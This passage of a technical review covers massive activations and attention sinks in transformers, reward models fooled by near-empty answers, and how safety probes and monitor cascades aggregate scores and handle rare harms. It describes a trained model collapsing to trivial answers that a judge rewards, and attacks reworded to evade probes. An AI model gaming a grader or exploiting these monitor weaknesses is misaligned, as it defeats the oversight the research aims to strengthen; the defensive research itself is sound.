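| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would fail. The damage tended to be worse when the extremes rose sharply in the first few layers and then stayed constant until the last few, but there were exceptions.

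### What the extremes do

The extremes are closely connected to attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different tokens. Each layer contains many attention heads. For every token, a head takes a weighted average of vectors computed from that token and earlier ones. The weights come from a softmax and add up to 1, so a head cannot give every token zero weight, even when none is useful. Many heads instead put most of their weight on one token, often the first, whose vector adds very little. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

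Extreme activations help create attention sinks through normalization, which divides a token's vector by its overall size before each attention step. Suppose a vector has 4,096 numbers, two of which are 2,500 and −1,500, while the rest have size 0.2. Normalization turns the two extremes into about 55 and −33 and shrinks the rest to 0.004, whereas without the extremes the rest would have become 1. The token's own content almost vanishes, so its vector is nearly the same in every text, and attention heads can learn to recognize it. A faulty reward in a GRPO group erases the differences among the other rewards through the same arithmetic, but here the model has learned to use the effect.

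*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced how the extreme values arise. One or two early blocks of the network strongly amplify any vector that points in a particular direction, and later blocks cancel the result by adding nearly opposite values. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention steps apply the same fixed transformation to it in every text, which turns its vector toward that direction. In the seven models tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced extreme values when placed first. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the trigger to a single number in the amplifying block's input.

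### Designs without extreme activations

Extreme activations are useful to the model but cause practical problems. In Gemma 3, they exceeded the largest number that a common 16-bit format can represent, about 65,500, and produced infinite values. They also make it harder to compress a model by storing its activations with fewer bits. If 16 evenly spaced levels cover the range from −2,600 to 2,600, the levels are about 350 apart, and a typical activation of 0.2 is indistinguishable from 0.

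Clipping large activations during training works poorly. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 2 billion parameters, in which activations normally reached about 6,000. Training failed when they clipped activations at 100 or 10. Clipping at 1,000 caused frequent loss spikes and a slightly higher final loss (1.970 compared with 1.964).

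Adding gates to the attention heads changed the result. A gate multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token, so the head can reduce its contribution without a sink. With gates, training succeeded even with activations clipped at 10, and the final loss was 1.960, compared with 1.957 without clipping. Most of the harm from clipping therefore came from removing the ungated network's only way to reduce a head's contribution.

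Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared several designs in models with 7 billion parameters. The sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

| Design | Perplexity | Largest activation | Sink ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 3,818 | 46.0% |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 520 | 44.7% |
| Tanh-based function in place of normalization | 10.0 | 153 | 61.0% |
| Gate on each attention head | 10.1 | 186 | 6.4% |

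All three alternatives removed most of the extreme activations without increasing perplexity, and two kept the attention sinks. *What Makes Position Zero Special* (2026) also reports strong sinks without large activations. Extreme activations are therefore only one way to produce a sink.

The two groups disagree about tanh. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, replacing normalization with a tanh-based function raised the final loss from 1.964 to 2.216, a 29% increase in perplexity. Learning rates may explain the difference between the groups. Qiu and colleagues used a rate of 0.0043 for their standard model, but their tanh version trained successfully only at 0.0005, the lowest rate they tried. Sun, Canziani and colleagues used 0.0003 for both versions, which may have suited the tanh version better.

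Some released models already avoid massive activations. Qiu and colleagues report a maximum activation of only 38.5 in Qwen3-Next, which has gated attention, and no massive activations in OpenAI's gpt-oss, which gives each head a learned sink that is separate from the text. Changes to the optimizer and other parts of training can also prevent massive activations. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, that has no extreme outliers.

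### Language-model judges and nearly empty answers

An unusual input can also mislead a system without producing any extreme value. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case, discovered when a training run collapsed. A language model was learning to solve problems. A second model, the judge, compared each answer with a reference solution and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The first model's answers shrank to generic introductions of fewer than 30 tokens, with no solution, but the judge kept accepting them. Squashing or clipping the reward would not have helped, because a mistaken reward of 1 has the same value as a correct one.

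The researchers then gave various judges ten trivial answers, each a blank space, a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. They used questions from five collections, three of them mathematical. The table shows how often each judge accepted these answers, first on average and then for the worst combination of answer and collection.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
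| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with added examples of trivial answers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These judges did well on normal answers. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, scored 0.88 for agreement with human graders, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A test that contained only serious attempts would have missed the problem.

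For the repair in the last row, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. After checking that none of the ten test answers was among the fragments, they added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. Agreement with human graders was 0.90, compared with 0.91 without the added examples. Ordinary judge training accounted for most of the improvement over the original Qwen2.5-7B, reducing the average from 12.6% to 1.1%, while the added examples mattered more for the worst case.

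Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five attempts was unreliable. A majority vote fails when the same weakness affects most of the votes. The combination lowered the average acceptance rate of Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised that of Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Removing the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the answer and the reference solution, worked much better in mathematics than in general reasoning. For Qwen2.5-72B, acceptance fell from 87.6% to 0% on grade-school math problems and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder ones. It fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a collection of general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to assess the answer. Banning known phrases would offer little protection, because an automated search found new ones with similar meanings that the judge also accepted.

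*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) reports a similar collapse during GRPO training, in which the model eventually produced empty answers that the judge approved. Across ten runs on mathematics problems, a hardened judge reduced the average number of wrongly approved answers from 655 to 42. In the run the paper examines most closely, the remaining errors were coherent but incorrect solutions, which a check for short or meaningless answers would not catch.

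## Benchmark tests of monitors that combine many scores

A language-model judge gives one verdict on a whole answer, but a probe scores every token, and a long prompt can contain a million tokens. The rule for combining these scores determines how much any one token affects the result. Benchmarks compare such rules by counting false alarms and misses on labelled cases.

### Six aggregation rules

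Let z₁, …, z_T be the scores of T tokens, with higher scores indicating harm. The main rules are:

- The mean is (z₁ + … + z_T)/T.
- The maximum is the largest of the scores.
- The softmax-weighted mean is w₁z₁ + … + w_Tz_T, where w_t = e^(z_t)/(e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_T)), so high scores get more weight.
- The exponential moving average (EMA) updates a running value after each token, e_t = αz_t + (1 − α)e_{t−1}. The monitor uses the highest value it reaches. A smaller α gives it a longer memory.
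- The rolling mean followed by a maximum averages every run of w consecutive tokens, (z_{t−w+1} + … + z_t)/w, and takes the highest average.
- The top-K average is the mean of the K highest scores.

An attention probe also calculates a weighted mean, but a second learned function sets the weights, so a token's weight need not depend on its score.

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, nearly all scoring −2, and the monitor raises an alarm if the combined score is above 0. In one case, a glitch gives a single token a score of +8. In another, each of the 16 tokens in a harmful passage scores +3. The last column is for the same passage in a prompt of a million tokens.

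| Rule | False spike | Harmful passage | Passage in a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.99 | −1.92 | −2.00 |
| Maximum | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Softmax-weighted mean | 7.57 | 1.54 | −1.99 |
| EMA with α = 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| EMA with α = 0.1 | −1 | 2.07 | 2.07 |
| Best 16-token average | −1.375 | 3 | 3 |
| Average of the top 8 tokens | −0.75 | 3 | 3 |

The mean misses the harmful passage, and the maximum raises an alarm in both cases. The softmax-weighted mean behaves like the maximum in the short prompt but like the mean in the long one, where a million small weights add up. The fast EMA does not separate the spike from the passage, but the slow EMA, the 16-token average and the top-8 average all do.

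These three rules would miss danger that shows up in only one token, since a correct score of +8 gives the same result as a false one. They also don't limit how much a single token can affect the result. The 16-token average gives each token a weight of one sixteenth, so a single score above 30 would still set off the alarm. Clipping every token score at 10 before averaging would prevent this, because one token could then raise its window's average to at most −1.25.

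### Google's tests on very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested these rules on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short prompts. The test included long prompts, averaging more than 900,000 tokens, that combined a harmful or harmless request with a large amount of code. Training on long prompts takes a lot of compute, so a rule that works on them without such training would be useful.

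The researchers chose each probe's alarm threshold to minimize a weighted average of its error rates. The weights were 50 for the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts, 5 for the false-negative rate on attacks, and 2 for the false-positive rate on harmless cybersecurity questions. Flagging an additional 1% of ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as missing an additional 10% of attacks.

Because this weighting applies to rates and attacks are rare, it penalizes a missed attack more than a false alarm, even though it gives the false alarm rate more weight. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, one missed attack counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms.

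The data for choosing thresholds contained only short prompts. The table shows how the probes performed with those thresholds on short and long prompts. Two of the probes use a maximum, one trained with attention weights and the other with the maximum itself.

| Monitor | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
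| Mean | 1.1% | 13.7% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| EMA with α = 0.5 | 1.0% | 11.4% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Maximum, trained with attention | 1.9% | 8.4% | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| Maximum, trained with maximum | 0.3% | 15.3% | 7.8% | 0.4% |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 0.7% | 8.6% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 9.4% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 0.3% | 8.6% | 0.7% | 6.1% |

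Miss rates across the rules ranged from 8% to 15% on short attacks and from 0% to 99% on long ones. A test with only short prompts would have made the choice of rule look fairly unimportant.

The mean failed because harmless tokens heavily outnumbered harmful ones. The attention probe failed for much the same reason, since its weights must also sum to 1 over the whole prompt. The paper's table shows that the attention probe missed 87.9% of long attacks and flagged no harmless prompts, although the text describes it as flagging too many long prompts. Results for a different error weighting agree with the table, with 92.2% of long attacks missed and again no harmless prompts flagged.

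The maximum has the opposite weakness, because every extra token is another chance for a false spike. If one token in a million has a false spike, about 0.1% of 1,000-token prompts contain one, but 63% of million-token prompts do. Training a probe with the maximum reduced its false alarm rate on long prompts from 44.0% to 7.8%, so the rate depended on training as well as on the rule for combining scores. But another version trained with the maximum, which combined 20 sets of learned weights, flagged 82.1% of harmless long prompts. The results of several probes that used a maximum also varied widely with the random starting point of training.

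The selected probe calculates an attention-weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and takes the highest. A long prompt no longer dilutes a harmful passage, and each token is averaged with nine others. The probe's performance was close to that of the attention probe trained on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much to train. The miss rates in the table match whole numbers out of 231, which suggests that the selected probe missed seven of 231 long attacks. With so few cases, its true miss rate on such prompts could plausibly be from about 1% to 6%.

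The selected probe was weaker on other kinds of attack, missing 26.3% of those that developed over several turns of conversation and 42.5% of those that another model had reworded to avoid detection. The attention-trained maximum missed only 2.7% and 3.9% of these, but flagged 70.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity.

The ranking of the rules also depends on the error weights. Kramár and colleagues report an overall test error of 6.2% for the mean and 8.6% for the EMA, but these figures match a weight of 2 on missed attacks, not the weight of 5 in the paper's formula. With a weight of 5, the error is about 12.3% for the mean and 8.5% for the EMA, so the EMA does better.

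Setting the threshold also requires weighing false alarms against missed attacks. In an earlier version of the analysis that gave less weight to missed attacks, the selected design flagged only 0.4% of harmless long prompts but missed 10.0% of long attacks.

Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the run that did best on the validation data. When they repeatedly resampled these runs, the selected design reliably beat the mean, EMA and ordinary attention probes, but its performance was indistinguishable from that of a design found by AlphaEvolve, Google's automated program-search system. The results therefore favor a group of designs that detect local evidence, but don't identify a single best one.

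### Teaching a probe which passages matter

Anthropic's researchers faced a related problem during training. Their monitor has to be able to stop an answer while the model is still writing it, so the probe must produce an estimate after every token. But the labels in the probe's training data apply only to whole exchanges, each made up of a user's request and the model's answer.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with training a probe by giving every token in an exchange the same label. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless text but only one later becomes harmful, ordinary training would label the shared opening harmful in one and harmless in the other. This would push the probe toward a 50% probability of harm throughout the opening, even though nothing harmful has happened yet.

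They made two changes. The first was to average the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens during training, so that one spurious score could not decide the result. The second was to give more weight to positions where the probe sees more evidence of harm. If z̄_t is the window average ending at token t, and ℓ_t is the ordinary classification loss there, the total loss is

Σ w_t · ℓ_t, with w_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s e^(z̄_s/τ)

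where τ controls how strongly the weights favor high scores. They used τ = 1.

If 984 window averages are −2 and 16 are +3, the 16 high ones get 71% of the total weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore give the harmless opening a low score while adding little to the loss. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting penalizes a confident false alarm heavily, because a window average of +3 has an ordinary loss of 3.05, compared with 0.13 for −2, and gets about 150 times as much weight. This weighting suits a monitor that may stop the answer at the first alarm.

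The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set every threshold so that the monitor would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Each training change alone reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and using both reduced it the most, to about 1.4%.

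A window of about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer ones did worse. This fits the idea that averaging removes false spikes, but averaging over too many tokens dilutes real evidence. The window sizes were compared on the same data used to test the final probe, so its result may be slightly too favorable.

Training on the highest probability of harm that the probe had reached so far did worse than the weighted loss, even though it matches how a monitor that stops the answer at the first alarm behaves. With a maximum, only the highest-scoring position affects the update, which can make training difficult. A gradual transition from ordinary probabilities to the maximum also did worse than the weighted loss.

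In use, the monitor replaces the sliding window with an exponential moving average (EMA), which stores only one number. An EMA with α = 0.12 has the same average delay as a 16-token window. The tests cut off exchanges at 20,000 tokens, so they do not show how the method would handle prompts as long as Google's.

### Requiring evidence from more than one window

The Anthropic probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate language-model classifiers did. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) attributes such errors partly to training that lets a few high-scoring tokens dominate. A biologist and an attacker may use the same technical terms, so a probe that learns to react to those terms will flag both.

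They kept the 16-token averages but trained the probe on the mean of the eight highest ones:

z_seq = (1/K) · (sum of the K highest window averages), with K = 8

The combined score uses the eight most suspicious windows in an exchange (K = 8), which worked better than using 4 or 16. A harmful exchange needs several high-scoring windows to get a high combined score, and a harmless exchange avoids one only if its eight most suspicious windows score low together.

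The windows overlap, however, so eight neighboring ones cover only 23 tokens. In the 1,000-token example, the false spike appears in 16 windows, so the top-8 average is still −1.375, the same as the best window's score. The harmful passage's result falls from 3 to 2.375. The rule therefore favors somewhat longer stretches of evidence but does not require evidence from eight separate places.

The second part of the method penalizes uneven scores. The penalty is the variance of the window averages, with each window weighted by σ(z̄_t/2) so that suspicious windows count more. A harmless exchange with the same score everywhere has no penalty. If 984 windows score −2 and 16 score +3, the weighted variance is 1.12, and training adds 0.01 times this to the loss.

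He and colleagues apply this penalty only to harmless exchanges. A harmful exchange may contain an initial request and a dangerous detail much later, with ordinary text between them, so its scores should be uneven. Penalizing this would train the probe to ignore real evidence. When the researchers applied the penalty to all exchanges in the chemical tests, performance fell by 0.7 to 1.5 points across their three models, although the smallest drop is well within the variation between runs.

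The next table shows the results on biological tests, measured by log-space AUROC. This summarizes the detection rate at false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, giving equal weight to each tenfold range. A perfect monitor scores 100.

| Training method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's rolling attention | 56.5 | 55.2 | 73.2 |
| Anthropic's smoothing and weighted loss | 65.4 | 60.9 | 70.5 |
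| Anthropic's method with penalty | 69.0 | 63.2 | 72.8 |
| Top-K | 78.8 | 77.7 | 82.9 |
| Top-K with penalty | 82.2 | 80.5 | 84.6 |

He and colleagues also report a 35.55% gain in the share of harmful cases detected at a false-positive rate of 1%. They call this an improvement relative to strong earlier methods, but it may be a difference in percentage points, because their other headline gain, 16.80%, is the difference between log-space AUROCs of 82.15 and 65.35 on Llama.

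The top-K rule produced most of the improvement on these tests, and the penalty added 2 to 3 points. After training, the monitor uses an EMA instead of the top-K rule on each new exchange, so the rule's benefit comes from what the probe learned.

On the chemical tests, the full method beat Anthropic's by only 1.7 to 2.8 points. The choice of activations mattered more there. The top-K probe improved by 6.6 to 12 points when it read the outputs of the model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of each layer that process tokens separately, instead of the vectors passed from layer to layer. Comparing two aggregation rules can therefore be misleading if the probes read different activations.

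The new method reduced the problem with technical terms but did not solve it. The researchers had a language model write harmless prompts that contained dangerous-sounding biological words, such as crossword clues and requests to correct a typing error. They kept the 448 that a second model rated as clearly innocent. Every probe and a language model trained as a classifier did worse on these than on the main tests. The top-K probe beat Anthropic's by 1.5 points on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen in ordinary AUROC, the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. Most probes also flagged a conversation about strategy in a video game about spreading a disease.

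### A maximum over learned features

Taking a maximum can work well when the text is shorter and the probe does it before computing any scores. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, used such a probe to detect hallucinations, which are false statements in a model's answers. The probe turns each token's activations into 256 learned features, takes the maximum of each feature over the whole answer, and combines the 256 results into one score. The features can reach their maxima at different tokens, so the probe can combine evidence from several parts of an answer, whereas taking the maximum of finished token scores would keep only one token's score.

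The researchers compared this design with one that averages each feature, using three language models and four sets of short questions. Taking the maximum did better in all 12 combinations of model and question set, by an average of 1.5 to 2.1 AUROC points, depending on the model. They also tested longer answers, with limits of 256 and 1,024 tokens. The table includes an earlier method, HaMI, which averages the top 10% of token scores.

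| Model and answer limit | Mean of features | Top 10% of token scores | Maximum of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 256 tokens | 0.768 | 0.683 | 0.781 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 1,024 tokens | 0.851 | 0.818 | 0.861 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, 256 tokens | 0.669 | 0.672 | 0.750 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, 1,024 tokens | 0.728 | 0.716 | 0.849 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 256 tokens | 0.753 | 0.730 | 0.781 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 1,024 tokens | 0.742 | 0.783 | 0.788 |

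The maximum's advantage over the mean depended on applying the learned layer first. When Fujikawa and Sato took the maximum of the raw activations and applied the learned layer afterwards, the maximum did worse than the mean in nine of the 12 short-answer combinations. For Llama 3.3 70B on trivia questions, the maximum had an AUROC of 0.937 with learned features and 0.880 with raw activations, while the mean had 0.911 and 0.913.

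They also give a mathematical reason to prefer the maximum. If only s of T tokens carry evidence, averaging divides their contribution by T, which also weakens the gradient that trains the detector to recognize them. Under the theorem's assumptions, using the maximum instead makes the gradient larger by a factor of at least the order of T/s, which is about 60 when 16 of 1,000 tokens are informative.

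However, the theorem assumes that every uninformative token has a feature value of exactly zero. This excludes false spikes, the main weakness of the maximum, so the theorem does not show that the maximum is better when they occur. The experiments are more relevant, but even the longest answers averaged under 1,000 tokens, far fewer than in Google's long prompts. AUROC also measures only how well a detector ranks cases, so it would not measure the harm from applying a threshold chosen on short texts to long ones.

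The labels and the small number of false answers are also reasons for caution. GPT-5 mini labeled the longer answers true or false without reference answers to check them against. At the 1,024-token limit, the training data contained only 69 false answers from the Mistral model and 35 from the larger Llama model.

### When the label depends on the whole conversation

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that rules based on a maximum generally did worse. Their probes are meant to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on six other datasets, using activations from Llama 3.3 70B.

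Attention, softmax weighting and the mean gave the best results. The maximum and the highest 40-token average usually did worse, and the last token's score alone did consistently poorly. The researchers suggest that the stakes often depend on the context of the whole conversation, and a rule that selects one token or passage may discard that context. The two maximum-based rules did nearly as well as the best methods only on a dataset of conversations between doctors and patients, where particular words may have been enough to identify a serious case.

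The amount of training data also affected the ranking. The mean did best with small training sets, while attention and softmax weighting needed more examples to outperform it. Performance also improved with the addition of just 32 examples from the kind of conversation the monitor would later be used on.

These probes were too inaccurate to block conversations by themselves. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using a probe to select conversations for a check that uses more computation, so that a false alarm wastes computation but does not interrupt a user. Real conversations may be harder to classify than the test conversations, because the researchers removed cases whose stakes were ambiguous.

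### Why no rule wins everywhere

He and colleagues ran several of these rules on the same datasets, which makes the rules easier to compare. The table shows each rule's log-space AUROC for probes on Llama 3.1 8B. The first two datasets contain harmless chemistry text that the probe must distinguish from requests about chemical weapons. The other four are test sets from McKenzie and colleagues.

| Dataset | Mean | Softmax | Attention | Rolling attention | Anthropic's method | Top-K with penalty |
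|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemPile, chemistry texts | 74.2 | 61.5 | 88.1 | 74.8 | 95.4 | 94.5 |
| WildChat, chemistry questions | 30.6 | 65.8 | 52.3 | 64.4 | 63.9 | 68.0 |
| HH-RLHF, general conversations | 64.9 | 77.5 | 75.1 | 71.1 | 72.1 | 74.3 |
| MT Samples, medical records | 88.5 | 84.1 | 90.3 | 76.3 | 86.2 | 79.9 |
| MTS Dialog, medical conversations | 98.4 | 92.6 | 98.2 | 86.1 | 92.4 | 91.1 |
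| ToolACE, tool use | 50.7 | 43.7 | 49.0 | 40.9 | 51.0 | 55.6 |

Five of the six methods have the best score on at least one dataset. The sixth, rolling attention, had the best score in a different test, on Gemma 2. Some of the gaps are unreliable. MTS Dialog has only 86 test cases, half of them harmless, so a single false alarm gives a false-positive rate of 2.3%. But the mean's drop from 88.5 on medical records to 30.6 on chemistry questions is much too large to dismiss as noise.

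He and colleagues point to two differences between the groups of datasets. The weapons-related exchanges average about 3,000 tokens, compared with about 300 for the high-stakes ones, and their labels follow more precise definitions written with expert advice.

A simple model shows why the location of the evidence matters. Suppose the scores of 1,000 harmless tokens vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how far three kinds of evidence move each result, in standard deviations of the relevant average or token score. The last row gives the threshold that keeps the false-positive rate at or below 1%. The threshold is higher for the last two rules because they take the highest of about a thousand values.

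| Evidence | Mean | Best 16-token average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token is 0.2 higher | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 16 adjacent tokens are 2 higher | 1.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| One token is 6 higher | 0.2 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Threshold | 2.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

Weak evidence spread throughout a text passes the threshold only under the mean, evidence in a short passage only under the rolling average, and a single decisive token only under the maximum. The high-stakes conversations resemble the first case, and a harmful request in a million tokens of code resembles the second.

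A monitor's performance also depends on how closely the inputs it sees in use match its training data. Kramár and colleagues tested their designs on public datasets where the training and test examples came from the same source. Ordinary attention had the highest median AUROC on these datasets, 0.983, compared with 0.979 for rolling attention. On long prompts that it had not been trained on, however, the same kind of probe missed 87.9% of attacks.

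A monitor can use several rules at once. In the simple model, running all three with a false-positive rate of a third of 1% each raises the thresholds only to 2.7, 4.5 and 4.5. The combined false-positive rate is still at most 1%, and each of the three kinds of evidence still passes one of the thresholds. Real token scores are not independent and may have heavier tails than this model assumes, so a developer would need to set the thresholds using harmless text of the same length as the text the monitor will process in practice.

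## Monitors observed in use

In use, the harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm sets off, although a benchmark counts every false alarm equally. If an alarm blocks an answer, the threshold must be high enough that ordinary users rarely trigger it, but it can be much lower if the alarm only prompts a closer look. A cascade takes advantage of this by checking everything with a monitor that uses little compute and sending suspicious cases to one that uses more.

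Suppose the first monitor, which uses little compute, flags 5% of harmless exchanges and 99% of harmful ones. It passes the flagged exchanges to a second monitor that uses more compute, which flags 1% of the harmless ones it receives and 99% of the harmful ones. Blocking every exchange the first monitor flags would interrupt 50,000 of every million harmless exchanges. The cascade blocks only exchanges that both monitors flag, so it interrupts 500 and still catches 98% of the harmful ones (0.99 × 0.99).

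This arrangement limits the consequence of the first monitor's score without changing the score itself. A score of 500 and a score just above the threshold both lead to a second look, but the full score is still available to the person or system doing the review. The weakness is that exchanges the first monitor doesn't flag never get a second look. In this example, even a perfect second monitor could not raise the detection rate above 99%.

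### Anthropic's trial on live traffic

Cunningham and colleagues ran a cascade on real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. It was a shadow deployment, so the cascade scored live traffic without affecting what users saw. A probe for dangerous weapons information checked every exchange and sent about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The complete system flagged 0.05% of traffic, so the classifier cleared about 99% of what the probe sent it.

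The researchers compare this with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported in 2025 for an earlier system. That comparison overstates the improvement, because their own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073% of traffic. The table shows the four systems they compared. A serious vulnerability is an attack that extracts detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost | Traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts |
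|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Cascade of probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The final system refused slightly more traffic than the two before it, but its clearest advantage is its lower running cost. In the cascade of two classifiers, the smaller one cost about a third as much per input as the larger one, but it read all the traffic and so accounted for 77% of the total cost. Replacing it with a probe removes nearly all of that cost.

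The figures on attacks are less certain. Paid testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system and 13 in 695,000 on the oldest. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield about four, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, so differences in traffic may explain some of the variation in refusals.

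A low flag rate alone is also not evidence that a monitor is accurate, since one that missed everything would have a flag rate of zero.

### When one score outvotes another

In Anthropic's cascade, the classifier does not replace the probe's verdict on an escalated exchange. The system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are logits, the values that a sigmoid would turn into probabilities, so they have no upper or lower limit. Suppose the alarm threshold is 0 and a glitch gives a harmless exchange a probe score of 12. The classifier gives it −6, which corresponds to a 0.25% probability of harm. The final score is 6.6 − 2.7 = 3.9, so the probe's score outweighs the classifier's and the system raises a false alarm. If the designer caps the probe score at 4, the final score becomes 2.2 − 2.7 = −0.5, and the exchange passes.

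This example illustrates the formula. Cunningham and colleagues report no such fault.

Without the cap, the classifier's score would have to fall below −14.7 to overrule a probe score of 12. With the cap, any classifier score below −4.9 overrules the probe, however high the probe's score. An attacker might disguise a request well enough to fool the classifier but not the probe, and the cap would then let the attack through. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less closely with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, and they think this is why combining a probe with a classifier worked so well. Limiting both scores to between −4 and 4 gives 2.2 − 1.8 = 0.4, which raises the alarm again. A designer who keeps the uncapped scores can send strong disagreements like this one to a person.

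### Acting directly on extreme scores

Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade at Google DeepMind that treats extreme probe scores in nearly the opposite way. The system clears a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper threshold, and sends it to a language model only if the score is in between.

The best version sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash on everything. Sending more cases to Flash increased the error, as expected if the probe is more accurate than Flash on cases where the probe's score is extreme. However, the error bars were wide and mostly overlapped. The results come from labelled test sets, so the 8% is not a share of live traffic.

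In Anthropic's cascade, a false probe score of 12 would trigger a second check, though the probe's score might outweigh the result. In Google DeepMind's, the same score could flag the prompt without a second check. Skipping that check saves computation if extreme scores are nearly always right, but it means the system relies most on the probe when a glitch has distorted the score most. Attackers want a low score instead, and both designs clear low-scoring cases without a further check.

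### Why most flags can be false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if harmful exchanges are rare enough. Suppose 10 in every million exchanges are harmful, and a monitor catches 98% of them and flags 0.05% of the rest. Per million exchanges, it flags an average of 9.8 harmful ones and about 500 harmless ones, so about 10 of 510 flags are correct. The table shows how this changes with other assumptions.

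| Harmful exchanges per million | False-positive rate | Total flags | Real flags | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 501 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 510 | 10 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 60 | 10 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 1,480 | 980 | 66% |

Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold would raise the share of flags that are true positives from 2% to 16%, while raising the detection rate from 98% to 100% would barely change it.

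In the 10-in-510 case, a reviewer reads about 50 harmless exchanges for every harmful one. Someone who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 98% of the time, so a reviewer's overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether the reviews are working.

The same arithmetic limits what a developer can reasonably automate. Refusing one answer is a small inconvenience to the 500 people affected in a million exchanges, but closing an account after a single flag would be a mistake 98% of the time. Repeated flags are better evidence. If false alarms were independent, a harmless user with 100 exchanges would have about a 5% chance of triggering at least one and a 0.1% chance of triggering two or more. But a biologist who asks similar technical questions every day may set off the same false alarm repeatedly.

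### Forecasting behavior too rare to appear in a test

A test of 1,000 prompts will probably miss a behavior that only one prompt in 100,000 brings out. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate such risks from the test prompts that came closest to producing the behavior. For each prompt, they measure the probability p that the model responds with the behavior, even if p is only one in a million. They get p either by sampling many answers or from the probabilities that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer. The forecast then takes three steps:

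1. Convert each p to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring higher.
3. Extend the line to a smaller share, such as one prompt in 100,000, and convert the score there back to a probability.

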